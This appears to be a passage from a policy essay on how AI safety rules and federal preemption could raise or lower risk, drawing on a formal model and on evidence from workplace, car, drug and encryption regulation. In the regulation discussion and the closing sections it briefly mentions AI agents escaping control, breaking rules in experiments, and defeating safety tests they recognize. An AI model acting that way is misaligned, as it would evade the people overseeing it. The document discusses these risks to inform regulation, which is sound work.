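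Without a rule, each company adds safety until a little more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Both stop at 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.50 and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the builder to sell a product with safety of at least 0.49, slightly below what customers already get, and requires nothing of the developer. The builder must then reach 0.49 however little the developer invests. If the developer invests nothing, the builder spends 0.49², or about 0.240, to earn 0.245, and still makes a tiny profit. The developer earns 0.245 without spending anything, which is more than the 0.1875 it made without the rule. It therefore stops investing, and safety falls to 0.49.

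A lower floor can reduce safety more. The developer is better off doing nothing once the floor exceeds 0.375, because half of the floor then exceeds 0.1875. Any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 therefore makes the product less safe than it would be without a rule, and a floor just over 0.375 makes it about a quarter less safe.

| Rule | Developer's safety | Product's safety | Developer's payoff | Builder's payoff |
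|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor just above 0.375 on the builder | 0 | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.047 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the builder | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Floor of 1 on the builder | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the product | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first and last rows are results from the paper. The middle three are calculated from its formulas, with the revenue split fixed at one half. In the paper's proof for the 0.49 floor, the companies also bargain over the split. The developer gets about 88 percent of the revenue and invests 0.245, and safety still falls to 0.49.

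When the floor is just above 0.375, the builder provides 0.125 more safety and the developer withdraws 0.25, so leakage is 200 percent. When the floor is 0.49, leakage is about 104 percent.

A strict floor on the builder alone does raise safety in this example, but it leaves the builder with no profit. With floors on both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. They could not reach this result through a promise. If the developer invested 0.5 on trust, the builder would earn the most by adding only 0.25, which would give the builder 0.3125 and the developer 0.125. The developer foresees this and doesn't invest. A law that binds both companies solves the problem, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

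Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get some of the revenue, at least one weak floor on the builder lowers safety. The range of harmful floors widens as the developer's share grows. By the same formulas, it runs from 0.45 to 0.50 if the developer gets 20 percent of the revenue, and from about 0.30 to 0.50 if it gets 80 percent. They also solved 49,686 versions in which the companies choose performance as well as safety, and found again that weak floors mainly on the builder could lower safety.

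The model shows that a safety rule can backfire, but not how often real rules do. Safety in the model is a single number, so the builder can make up for anything the developer leaves out. In practice, a company that sells software to hospitals can filter a chatbot's answers, but it can't protect the developer's model weights from thieves. The model also has perfect enforcement and no rival developers or open-weight alternatives, so it can't show how evasion, competition or deliberate misuse would change the result.

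The model also assumes that customers pay for safety. If they paid only a tenth as much, safety would be 0.05 without a rule under the same formulas, and a weak floor could lower it by at most 0.0125, because the developer would have almost no safety spending to cut. The result is therefore more worrying for a product's everyday reliability than for its possible use in a biological attack, which customers pay little to prevent.

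### Work that moves to less careful developers

Opponents of AI rules often warn that they will push work to other countries. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, argued in June 2026 that fifty different state laws would mean "falling behind China", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

When a safety rule pushes work to developers it doesn't cover, total risk rises above its old level only if those developers pose more risk per unit of work than the covered developers did before the rule. For example, a rule might halve covered developers' risk per unit of work but push some of the work to developers who pose four times the covered developers' original risk. Total risk would then exceed its old level if more than a seventh of the work moved (6/7 × 0.5 + 1/7 × 4 = 1, where 1 is the old level).

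There is little evidence that safety rules push frontier AI work elsewhere. Just over five months after California's SB 53 took effect, *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) still described California as home to most of the relevant companies' employees. SB 53 requires little of these companies, so this is a weak test of whether a strict law would lead them to move their work.

A law can also make moving abroad less useful. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would cover any company in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained a model above the compute threshold. A developer that moved its laboratory abroad but kept selling to Americans would probably remain covered. It would not be covered if it also stopped selling to Americans, and neither would a foreign developer whose only connection to the American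 market is that Americans download its open weights.

A rule might also intensify a race between AI developers. If a developer leads its rivals by four months and a law delays only that developer by three, its lead shrinks to one month, and it may cut corners elsewhere to stay ahead. A delay that applies to every rival leaves their order unchanged. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, MichaelDickens (2026) points out that American AI companies mostly feel pressure from each other. If so, a federal rule could ease most of the race by binding all of them. He supports a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, so he has no motive to play down the danger of competition.

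His essay treats export controls as having almost no drawbacks, because they slow foreign competitors. One reader replied that they damage the goodwill needed for international cooperation on AI. Both effects are plausible. A control that delays competitors by a few months could still raise risk if it made a later agreement with China much less likely, but nobody can yet quantify that tradeoff. Chinese chips replacing the restricted ones is a smaller worry for now, since Huawei remains far behind Nvidia.

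### Rules shaped by the companies they bind

Regulatory capture usually makes a rule useless rather than harmful. A captured rule raises risk only if it displaces something better, such as an existing law or a stricter bill that would otherwise have passed.

A safety rule can prompt lawsuits that lead lawmakers to weaken it, and Colorado may be an example. The state passed a broad AI Act in 2024, mainly to prevent biased decisions by algorithms. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and Colorado rewrote the law before any court had ruled. In May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The law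 was not about frontier models, and the timing does not prove that the lawsuits caused the change.

Companies also fail to block some AI laws. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

Audits can also lead to capture, though less visibly. Illinois requires frontier developers to have outside audits, but each developer pays its own auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble, because the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Commerce Department official would license auditors, and Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on their independence. Developers would still hire the auditors, but the official's power to revoke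 licenses would give auditors a reason to be honest, provided the official used it.

Industry influence could also show up in the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, above which the rules apply. According to a summary from Trahan's office, the Commerce official could raise these thresholds, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. As algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing power and stay under a fixed threshold. An official who could only raise that threshold could exempt more developers but would have no way to bring these ones under the rules.

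Industry support alone is poor evidence that a bill reflects capture. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and outside audits. Companies may also want a law that binds their partners and rivals, as in Laufer's model, and that would explain their calls for a slower pace as well as a selfish motive would. A more useful test is what a bill would require of a company beyond what it already does, and which stricter rules the bill would remove.

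### Compliance without protection

A rule can create false assurance. People who see that a company has complied may conclude that its model is safe and drop their own precautions. Suppose a required test makes each use of a model for sensitive work 10 percent less dangerous, but customers who trust the test use the model for such work 20 percent more often. The total risk from that work rises by 8 percent (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08).

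California's SB 53 is the clearest example so far. Bullock writes that xAI complies with the law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms. The state has no realistic way to demand the detail that other developers provide. MichaelDickens adds that requiring companies to follow their own frameworks may encourage them to write weak ones. Companies also change their frameworks without announcing it, which makes it even harder for outsiders to know what they have promised.

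This evidence shows that formal compliance can mean little, but not that anyone became less careful as a result. Large customers may run their own tests, and most people have never heard of a safety framework. An official-sounding certificate, such as a statement that an independent body has verified a model, seems more likely to make people less careful than a safety framework does.

Minimum standards would help. The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would have let the Commerce Department set the "minimum quality" of safety frameworks and model reports. But the draft did not make clear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's precautions inadequate, so a company could hire an auditor, open its records and then ignore the findings. The FRONTIER Act covers this only when an auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The auditor would have to refer it to the Secretary of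 Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model.

In ordinary cases, auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under this standard, they could approve very dangerous models. If a model had expected benefits of $500 billion and a 10 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage would be $100 billion and the model could pass. The company could truthfully advertise that the model's risk was "acceptable." Congress could avoid this by capping the allowed risk, however large the benefits.

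### Weak rules against strong rules

Some people who want strict limits on AI worry that a weak law will use up the political support for a strong one. Legislators have limited time, and after passing one AI law they may feel they have dealt with the subject. But the staff, reports and habits that a weak law creates could also make the next one easier to pass.

MichaelDickens looked for research on which effect is larger and found it inconclusive. The most rigorous study he found was a 1983 review of the foot-in-the-door effect, the idea that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. Its results were mixed and sometimes showed the opposite effect. He prefers to campaign for strong rules but welcomes weak ones, and notes that publicly supporting SB 53 had almost no downside for safety groups because the bill was not competing with a stricter one.

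Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, defended New York's RAISE Act while it awaited the governor's signature. He criticized people who agree that AI could cause disasters but reject each actual bill as imperfect. Critics of the act had complained about vague terms, the size of the fines and an overstretched attorney general. Salib replied that such complaints apply to almost any law, and that the likely alternative was no law at all. He also predicted that Congress would not act on AI safety soon, and eighteen months later it still hasn't. Blocking the state laws to wait for a federal one would have left no such law in place during the incidents of 2026.

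After passing a first AI law, states have moved toward both stricter and weaker rules. California's governor vetoed the strict SB 1047 in 2024, but the state passed SB 53 in 2025, and its officials now recommend compulsory testing and emergency shutdowns. The June draft borrowed heavily from the California and New York laws, and Illinois built on them by adding audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). But California's latest proposals followed the Hugging Face break-in, which probably contributed more to them than SB 53 did. Colorado, however, replaced its law with a weaker one.

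A simple calculation suggests how strong the fatigue effect would have to be for a weak law to do harm. Suppose a weak law removes 10 percent of a risk and a strong one removes 50 percent. Without the weak law, the strong one has a 30 percent chance of passing, so the expected reduction is 15 percent. If passing the weak law cut that chance to 20 percent, the expected reduction would still rise to 18 percent (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10). The weak law would do harm only if it cut the chance below 12.5 percent. If the weak law removed just 1 percent of the risk, that threshold would be about 29 percent, so almost any fatigue would cause it to do harm. Campaigners therefore have much better reason to support a modest law that works than a symbolic one.

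### When Congress displaces state law

Preemption is the most direct way for a federal law to remove protection, because Congress can cancel the laws of every state at once. The clearest example is a ban on state rules that puts nothing in their place, like the ten-year ban the Senate rejected in 2025. Salib argued that the ban was unnecessary because no state then had a law on catastrophic AI risk, so there was no patchwork of state laws to fix, and Congress could still act if one developed later.

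The Trump administration has also opposed state laws without relying on a federal statute. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader in February 2026 that a Republican's bill on frontier models was "unfixable". The bill would have required safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, and no federal rule took its place.

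The Great American AI Act draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and accept outside audits, with fines of up to $1 million a day. It would also have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI. In exchange, states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the ban would have displaced a California law on disclosing training data as well as the three states' frontier laws.

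Bullock thinks the clause would have gone much further. The draft's definition of development included choosing training goals, training a model and deciding whether it was safe to release. Courts often look at a state law's effect rather than its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses in a way that only federal law could. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state law requiring chatbot operators to protect children if operators could comply only by retraining the model. Bullock considered the draft's federal framework the best so far, but thought this clause would make the draft do more harm than good.

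The sponsors saw the draft as one standard with several enforcers. State attorneys general could have asked for the nonpublic reports and sued under the federal law, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). If federal officials caught 10 percent of violations and state officials independently caught 30 percent, together they would catch 37 percent. That is an advantage when an administration has little interest in enforcement, but state officials could enforce only the duties that Congress had written.

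Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan proposed a further change on November 19.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Discussion draft | Introduced bill | Outline without bill text |
| What states could not do | Regulate the development of any AI model for three years | Impose new duties on AI developers over catastrophic frontier risk in transparency, audits and incident reporting | Keep rules weaker than the federal ones |
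| Stricter state rules in the same areas | Displaced | Barred | Allowed |

The July bill would still let states regulate those who deploy or use AI, protect minors and apply general laws, such as the nuisance law behind California's suit against OpenAI. It is close to the one-for-one exchange that Bullock had called a reasonable compromise. Caleb Knapp of the group Secure AI Now called the bill the "strongest federal frontier bill to date", according to Capitol Releases.

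### What the FRONTIER Act would add and remove

The July bill would give more protection than SB 53 in several ways. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control and, according to the sponsors' summary, does not require that anyone be hurt, so the Hugging Face intrusion would probably have counted. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation per day, so a violation that lasted a month could cost a company $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The main duties would also apply to a company with $100 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI development over three years. SB 53 exempts such a company from most duties because its revenue is below $500 million.

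A developer can also be covered by California's SB 53 but not by the federal bill. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would have to publish a framework under SB 53, but it would fall below the federal bill's $1 billion spending threshold. The federal bill would also bar California from imposing new framework duties on that developer.

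States would lose more in later years. California plans to shorten the deadline for incident reports to 48 hours and to require outside testing. The shorter deadline would be a new duty in one of the three closed areas, and the testing requirement probably would be too. Under the November outline, both could go ahead if they were more protective than the federal rule. The difference could matter soon. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and they expect that states may move faster than Congress.

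The bill would also make the Secretary of Commerce the only federal official who could restrict a frontier model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Developers would be protected from improvised measures like the export controls of June, and could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order. But if the Secretary refused to act on a real danger, no other federal official could restrict the model on those grounds.

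### When one national rule helps

Supporters of uniformity reasonably argue that differing state rules waste effort. If three states require reports of the same incident in three formats by three deadlines, engineers may spend the first day writing reports instead of containing the AI agents. The usual figures overstate this problem for frontier models. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, but these cover AI in general. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are very similar, since copying a good law is easier than writing a different one.

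CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate measures economic growth, so even if it is right, it does not show that preemption would make anyone safer.

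The better safety argument for a national rule is that the federal government has more capacity to regulate. Bullock points out that federal agencies have far more experience writing technical rules than any state, and that only the federal government can realistically handle the most sensitive national security work. Such expertise takes years to build, so an early federal law could be valuable even if its first rules were modest. But Congress can get this benefit without preemption, by funding an agency and leaving stricter state laws in place.

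Suppose a federal rule removes 20 percent of a risk every year and never changes, while state rules remove 10 percent in the first year and improve by 10 percentage points a year. If the federal rule is a ceiling, which bars stricter state rules, 20 percent of the risk is removed in each of the first four years. State rules alone would remove 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. If the federal rule is a floor, which allows stricter state rules, the totals are 20, 20, 30 and 40 percent. The example assumes that one state's rule protects everyone, which is roughly true when a developer trains one model for the whole country. If states never improved their rules, a ceiling would remove as much risk as a floor.

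Congress could also lower protection by letting states regulate how AI is used but not how it is developed. If the remaining rules were weak, this would resemble the harmful case in Laufer's model, because developers could leave safety to the companies that adapt their models. The June draft guarded against this with federal duties on developers. Those duties and the freeze on state laws would both have expired after three years, though Congress could have renewed one without the other.

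A floor can also be hard to apply, because it may be unclear which law is more protective. For example, a state might require reports within two days but cover fewer kinds of incident than a federal rule with a 15-day deadline. Congress could have judges compare each duty separately, which would keep the state's deadline and the federal list of incidents. Companies would then have to follow a mixture of state and federal rules, which they hoped a federal law would end.

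Some bills in other fields avoid this difficulty by overriding any state rule that differs from the federal one. A draft food safety bill from April 2026 would displace state requirements "not identical to" federal ones. Legal 500's *The FRESH Act Could Upend The Patchwork Of State PFAS Laws* (2026) explains that this could cancel stricter limits on PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, in food packaging in Maine, Washington, California and Minnesota. Such a clause is easy to apply, but it removes every state rule that is stricter than the federal one.

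Congress may have to choose between a federal law with a ceiling and no federal law. Representative Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast, and is drafting a bill with a floor. But Republicans may refuse to vote for a floor, and a bill needs some of their votes to pass the Senate. If no federal law can pass without a ceiling, the July bill would be worth considering only if the ceiling expired after a few years and the agency could update the federal duties in the meantime. Without both conditions, keeping the state laws and waiting would probably protect people better.

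## What safety regulation achieved in other industries

The warnings that an AI rule could backfire rest mostly on formal models and invented numbers, because AI laws are new. In older industries, researchers have used decades of injury and death counts to measure what happened when officials inspected factories, set standards for cars and sped up drug reviews. The results of the federal attempt to stop encryption software from spreading are harder to measure, but that attempt is the closest precedent for controlling AI models.

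### Workplace inspections

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets federal rules on workplace safety, and its inspectors and state agencies enforce them. For a long time, the effect of inspections on injuries was hard to measure, because inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident. Injury rates usually fall after a sudden rise, whether or not an inspector comes. If a factory was inspected after a bad year with 12 injuries and then had its normal 6 the next year, the inspection would seem to have cut injuries by half even if it did nothing.

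California's agency, Cal/OSHA, avoided this problem between 1996 and 2006 by inspecting some randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that the agency did not choose. Because the agency chose at random, the two groups should otherwise have been alike on average, as in a drug trial.

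Levine (2012) told Congress that he and his colleagues counted injuries using workers' compensation claims instead of the injury logs that employers keep for OSHA, because inspectors often tell employers to keep better logs. An inspection can therefore make recorded injuries rise while actual injuries fall.

The inspected firms had 9.4 percent fewer injuries than the comparison group, and their injury costs were 26 percent lower. The improvement lasted at least five years. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent range for employment ran from a fall of 0.5 percent to a rise of 5.8 percent, so large job losses are unlikely. The range for sales ran from a fall of 8.4 percent to a rise of 8.8 percent, so the study does not rule out a substantial loss of business.

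The result is also evidence about the rules themselves. Levine argues that if most of them had been expensive and useless, enforcing them would have raised costs without preventing injuries.

A larger study covered a federal program for the most hazardous workplaces outside construction. Between 2001 and 2010, 13,251 of these workplaces entered a lottery that OSHA used to choose which to inspect. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, being chosen reduced injuries that kept people off work by 3 percent over about four years, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. The 3 percent figure understates the effect of an inspection, because about a fifth of the chosen workplaces were not inspected in that time and OSHA later inspected some of those it had not chosen.

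*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimated that an actual inspection in the same program reduced serious injuries by 9 percent over five years, preventing 2.4 injuries. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 per injury prevented. Using Arnold Ventures' more cautious estimate of 0.8 injuries prevented, the cost was $4,250 per injury.

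These are good results for the workplaces that inspectors reach, but OSHA covers about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1 percent of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). If inspectors visit 1 percent of workplaces, those workplaces account for 3 percent of all injuries, and the visits reduce those injuries by 9 percent, then the visits directly prevent about 0.3 percent of injuries nationwide. Any larger benefit must come from repeated inspections over several years or from employers who improve safety because they fear a visit. Neither study measured these effects.

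Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to find the workplaces where an inspection would help most. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) notes that choosing workplaces by reported injuries alone sends inspectors to many firms that follow every rule and misses dangerous firms that underreport their injuries. An AI regulator that inspected the developers with the most incident reports could make the same mistake.

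### Car standards and riskier driving

In the 1960s, the federal government began to require seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features in new cars (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). The economist Sam Peltzman claimed that drivers had responded by taking more risks (*Regulation of Automobile Safety*, 1975). He estimated from trends in deaths and economic conditions what the death rate would have been without the rules, then compared it with the actual rate. He concluded that crashes had become less deadly but more common, and that the rules had saved no lives overall.

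Drivers could plausibly cancel the benefit of a safety device by driving more dangerously. If the device makes each crash 20 percent less likely to kill someone, a 25 percent increase in crashes leaves the number of deaths unchanged (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). The net effect depends on how much more dangerously people actually drive.

Most studies after Peltzman's found a much smaller increase in risky driving. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some increase, but the benefits of the safety devices far outweighed it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no increase.

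*An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) supports Peltzman. It followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, including 271 who switched to a car with an airbag, and found that neither airbags nor antilock brakes had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. Careful drivers were more likely to buy the safer cars, which can make a device look more effective than it is. However, only 16 of the accidents in the sample caused an evident injury or worse, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

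Seat belt laws provide a better test because states adopted them at different times, so researchers can compare deaths in states that had just passed a law with deaths in states that had not. They can also check whether pedestrian and cyclist deaths rose, as would be expected if wearing seat belts made drivers reckless. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that seat belts saved lives, though fewer than the government assumed, and found no significant evidence of riskier driving.

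*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the comparison to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in cars by 5 to 9 percent. Laws that let police issue a ticket only after stopping the driver for something else had a weaker and less certain effect. Both kinds of law required belts, so the difference suggests that enforcement matters. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not change in most of the paper's calculations but rose in some, so Peltzman's effect may exist on a small scale.

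Peltzman now calls his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" but still defends the principle behind it. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he says a rule that forbids something doesn't remove people's reason for wanting to do it. AI users who trust a required safety test too much would be responding similarly.

In *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that federal car standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. The agency estimated how well each technology worked and applied the results to crash records. It valued all the benefits, including injuries avoided, at $17.3 trillion and the costs at about $1 trillion.

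Part of this benefit would have existed without the rules, because manufacturers installed some of the technology voluntarily. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), the agency's own study, attributes 63 percent of the benefits to the standards and 37 percent to voluntary adoption. If the same split applies to deaths prevented, the standards prevented about 540,000. An estimate of what AI rules achieve would also need to exclude the benefits of safety measures that developers adopt voluntarily.

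Even the total number of deaths prevented is uncertain, because it depends heavily on how many people would have died otherwise, which nobody can observe. Leon Robertson, an injury researcher who had criticized Peltzman's method in 1977, estimated that traffic safety measures prevented 5.8 million deaths between 1968 and 2015. His figure includes measures such as drunk-driving enforcement, but it is still almost ten times an earlier government estimate for a similar period (FairWarning's *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths*).

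Maheshri and Winston argue in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (2026) that much of this research overstates the effects of safety technology. Crash tests leave out drivers' behavior, and police records include only people who crashed. They advise the government not to rush to require autonomous safety features in new cars based on such estimates. Their criticism casts doubt on the exact number of lives saved, but it applies less to the comparisons between states, which include people who did not crash.

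### Drug approval and the cost of delay

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it. This can prevent great harm, as it did in the early 1960s, when an FDA reviewer withheld approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. But patients can also die while they wait for the FDA to approve a medicine that works.

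A 1992 law made it possible to measure part of the tradeoff between speed and safety in drug approval. Drug companies began to pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency agreed to meet deadlines. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that the economic gain from medicines reaching patients sooner as a result was equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that the harm from medicines that companies submitted in those years and later withdrew as unsafe was at most 56,000 years of life.

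Faster review therefore seems to have done more good than harm, even with the least favorable pair of figures. The life-years come from a calculation of economic value, so they are less direct evidence than a count of patients who survived. The study compares faster approval with slower approval, so it does not show what would happen if companies needed no approval at all.

A federal review of AI models could similarly delay useful products, such as tools for medical research and computer security. The FDA's experience suggests that a government can shorten such delays by paying for enough reviewers. With its current budget, CAISI would have trouble reviewing every frontier model both quickly and well.

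### Encryption export controls

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon because intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Companies could generally export software only if its keys were short, typically 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key is about 65,000 times as hard to guess as a 40-bit one.

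U.S. export controls failed to keep strong encryption inside the country. Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Supporters later printed its source code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program. Foreign companies also made their own encryption products, and a 1999 George Washington University survey counted 805 of them from 35 countries.

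By then the controls were hurting American software companies, whose foreign customers could buy stronger products elsewhere, and online shops needed secure payments. In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled that the restrictions on publishing source code violated the First Amendment, though it later withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case. In January 2000, the government let companies export consumer encryption products with keys of any length after a technical review.

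The rules also weakened security for ordinary users. In 1995, a French student broke the 40-bit encryption in the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days, using about 120 computers. Many websites kept supporting weak export keys long after the law stopped requiring them. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan et al., 2015) showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using such keys. After a week of computation, they could break connections to 7 percent of the most popular secure websites, each in about a minute.

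The controls may still have helped intelligence agencies for several years by slowing the spread of strong encryption. Any such benefit is secret, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the harm.

People can copy open-weight AI models almost for free, just as they can encryption software. But a skilled programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics, while training a frontier model requires thousands of scarce chips. The government therefore has a better chance of delaying the first release of a dangerous AI model than it had of delaying encryption, though it loses that advantage once the weights are public. The weak keys also show the danger of rules that make every user's tools less secure in order to hinder a few criminals.

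### Five conditions for applying these lessons to AI

Five conditions help determine whether a safety rule works and whether anyone can tell:

1. The harm is frequent enough to count, so researchers can measure the rule's benefit.
2. Its cause is known, so regulators can choose a precaution that works.
3. Few producers are responsible, so inspectors can reach them all.
4. The technology changes slowly, so the rule does not soon become outdated.
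5. No adversary adapts to the rule, so less of the harm returns by other routes.

The ratings below are rough judgments. AI has three rows because its dangers differ so much.

| Case | Frequent harm | Known cause | Few producers | Slow change | No adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace inspections | Yes | Mostly | No | Mostly | Mostly |
| Car standards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
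| Drug approval | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Encryption controls | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI-made fraud and fake images | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI agents escaping control | Small incidents only | Partly | Yes, at the frontier | No | Partly |
| AI-assisted biological attack | No | Partly | Only at first | No | No |

Drivers and employers may respond to a safety rule in ways regulators don't want, but they rarely want an accident to happen. Fraudsters and terrorists intend harm and will look for a way around the rule. An AI agent falls somewhere between these groups because it may not aim to hurt anyone, but it can defeat a safety test if it recognizes one, much as an adversary would.

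A rule can succeed without meeting every condition. Workplace inspections reduced injuries where they took place, although there were far too many employers for inspectors to visit them all. A regulator could inspect every leading American developer of frontier AI several times a year, but it would be less sure what to look for. Researchers could measure the results of car and workplace regulation only because accidents were common, so these two cases are also a favorable sample of safety regulation.

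Bommasani and colleagues think older industries offer useful lessons for AI. Seat belts did not stop cars from carrying people where they wanted to go, and detailed building codes have not stopped construction. They also think the tobacco industry shows why outsiders should verify what AI companies say about risk. Cigarette companies hid what they knew about the danger and lobbied for a weak warning label, and federal regulation displaced tougher state efforts.

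They acknowledge that the comparison has limits. The United States took almost a decade to require the modern seat belt after Volvo introduced it in 1959, and AI is changing too fast for such a long debate. Governments can also regulate cars and buildings within their borders more easily than software. People can protect themselves by wearing a seat belt or giving up smoking, but they can't opt out of AI's effects on society.

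Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, are doubtful about copying drug approval for AI. A medicine stays the same after approval, but developers and users can keep changing an AI model or connect it to new tools, so it is hard to say exactly what the government would have approved. Regulators also know less about the possible harms of AI than about those of drugs, and many companies may have contributed to a single AI product. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out an approval system but think regulators would first need better tests and experience with other kinds of rules.

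Fast technical change is a problem even for rules that work. A critic of OSHA complained in a 1979 article, now on the Cato Institute's website, that the agency's detailed standards took a long time to write and tended to "freeze technology". An AI rule that required one specific safeguard could have the same effect. A rule that only required a result, such as keeping agents out of other companies' systems, would leave developers free to find better methods, but it would be harder to enforce before an accident because inspectors could not simply check for the safeguard.

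AI regulators could also choose at random whom to inspect, the method that made the workplace evidence so strong. There are too few frontier developers for a useful comparison between inspected and uninspected companies, but each one runs many experiments with agents. An inspector could randomly select which research teams to visit, then compare how often agents broke the rules in visited and unvisited teams. If agents break the rules in 2 percent of experiments and inspections halve that rate, an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement would require about 2,300 experiments in each group, or somewhat more if experiments by the same team tend to fail together. The comparison would measure only small violations, and regulators would still have to judge whether preventing them also makes a catastrophe less likely.
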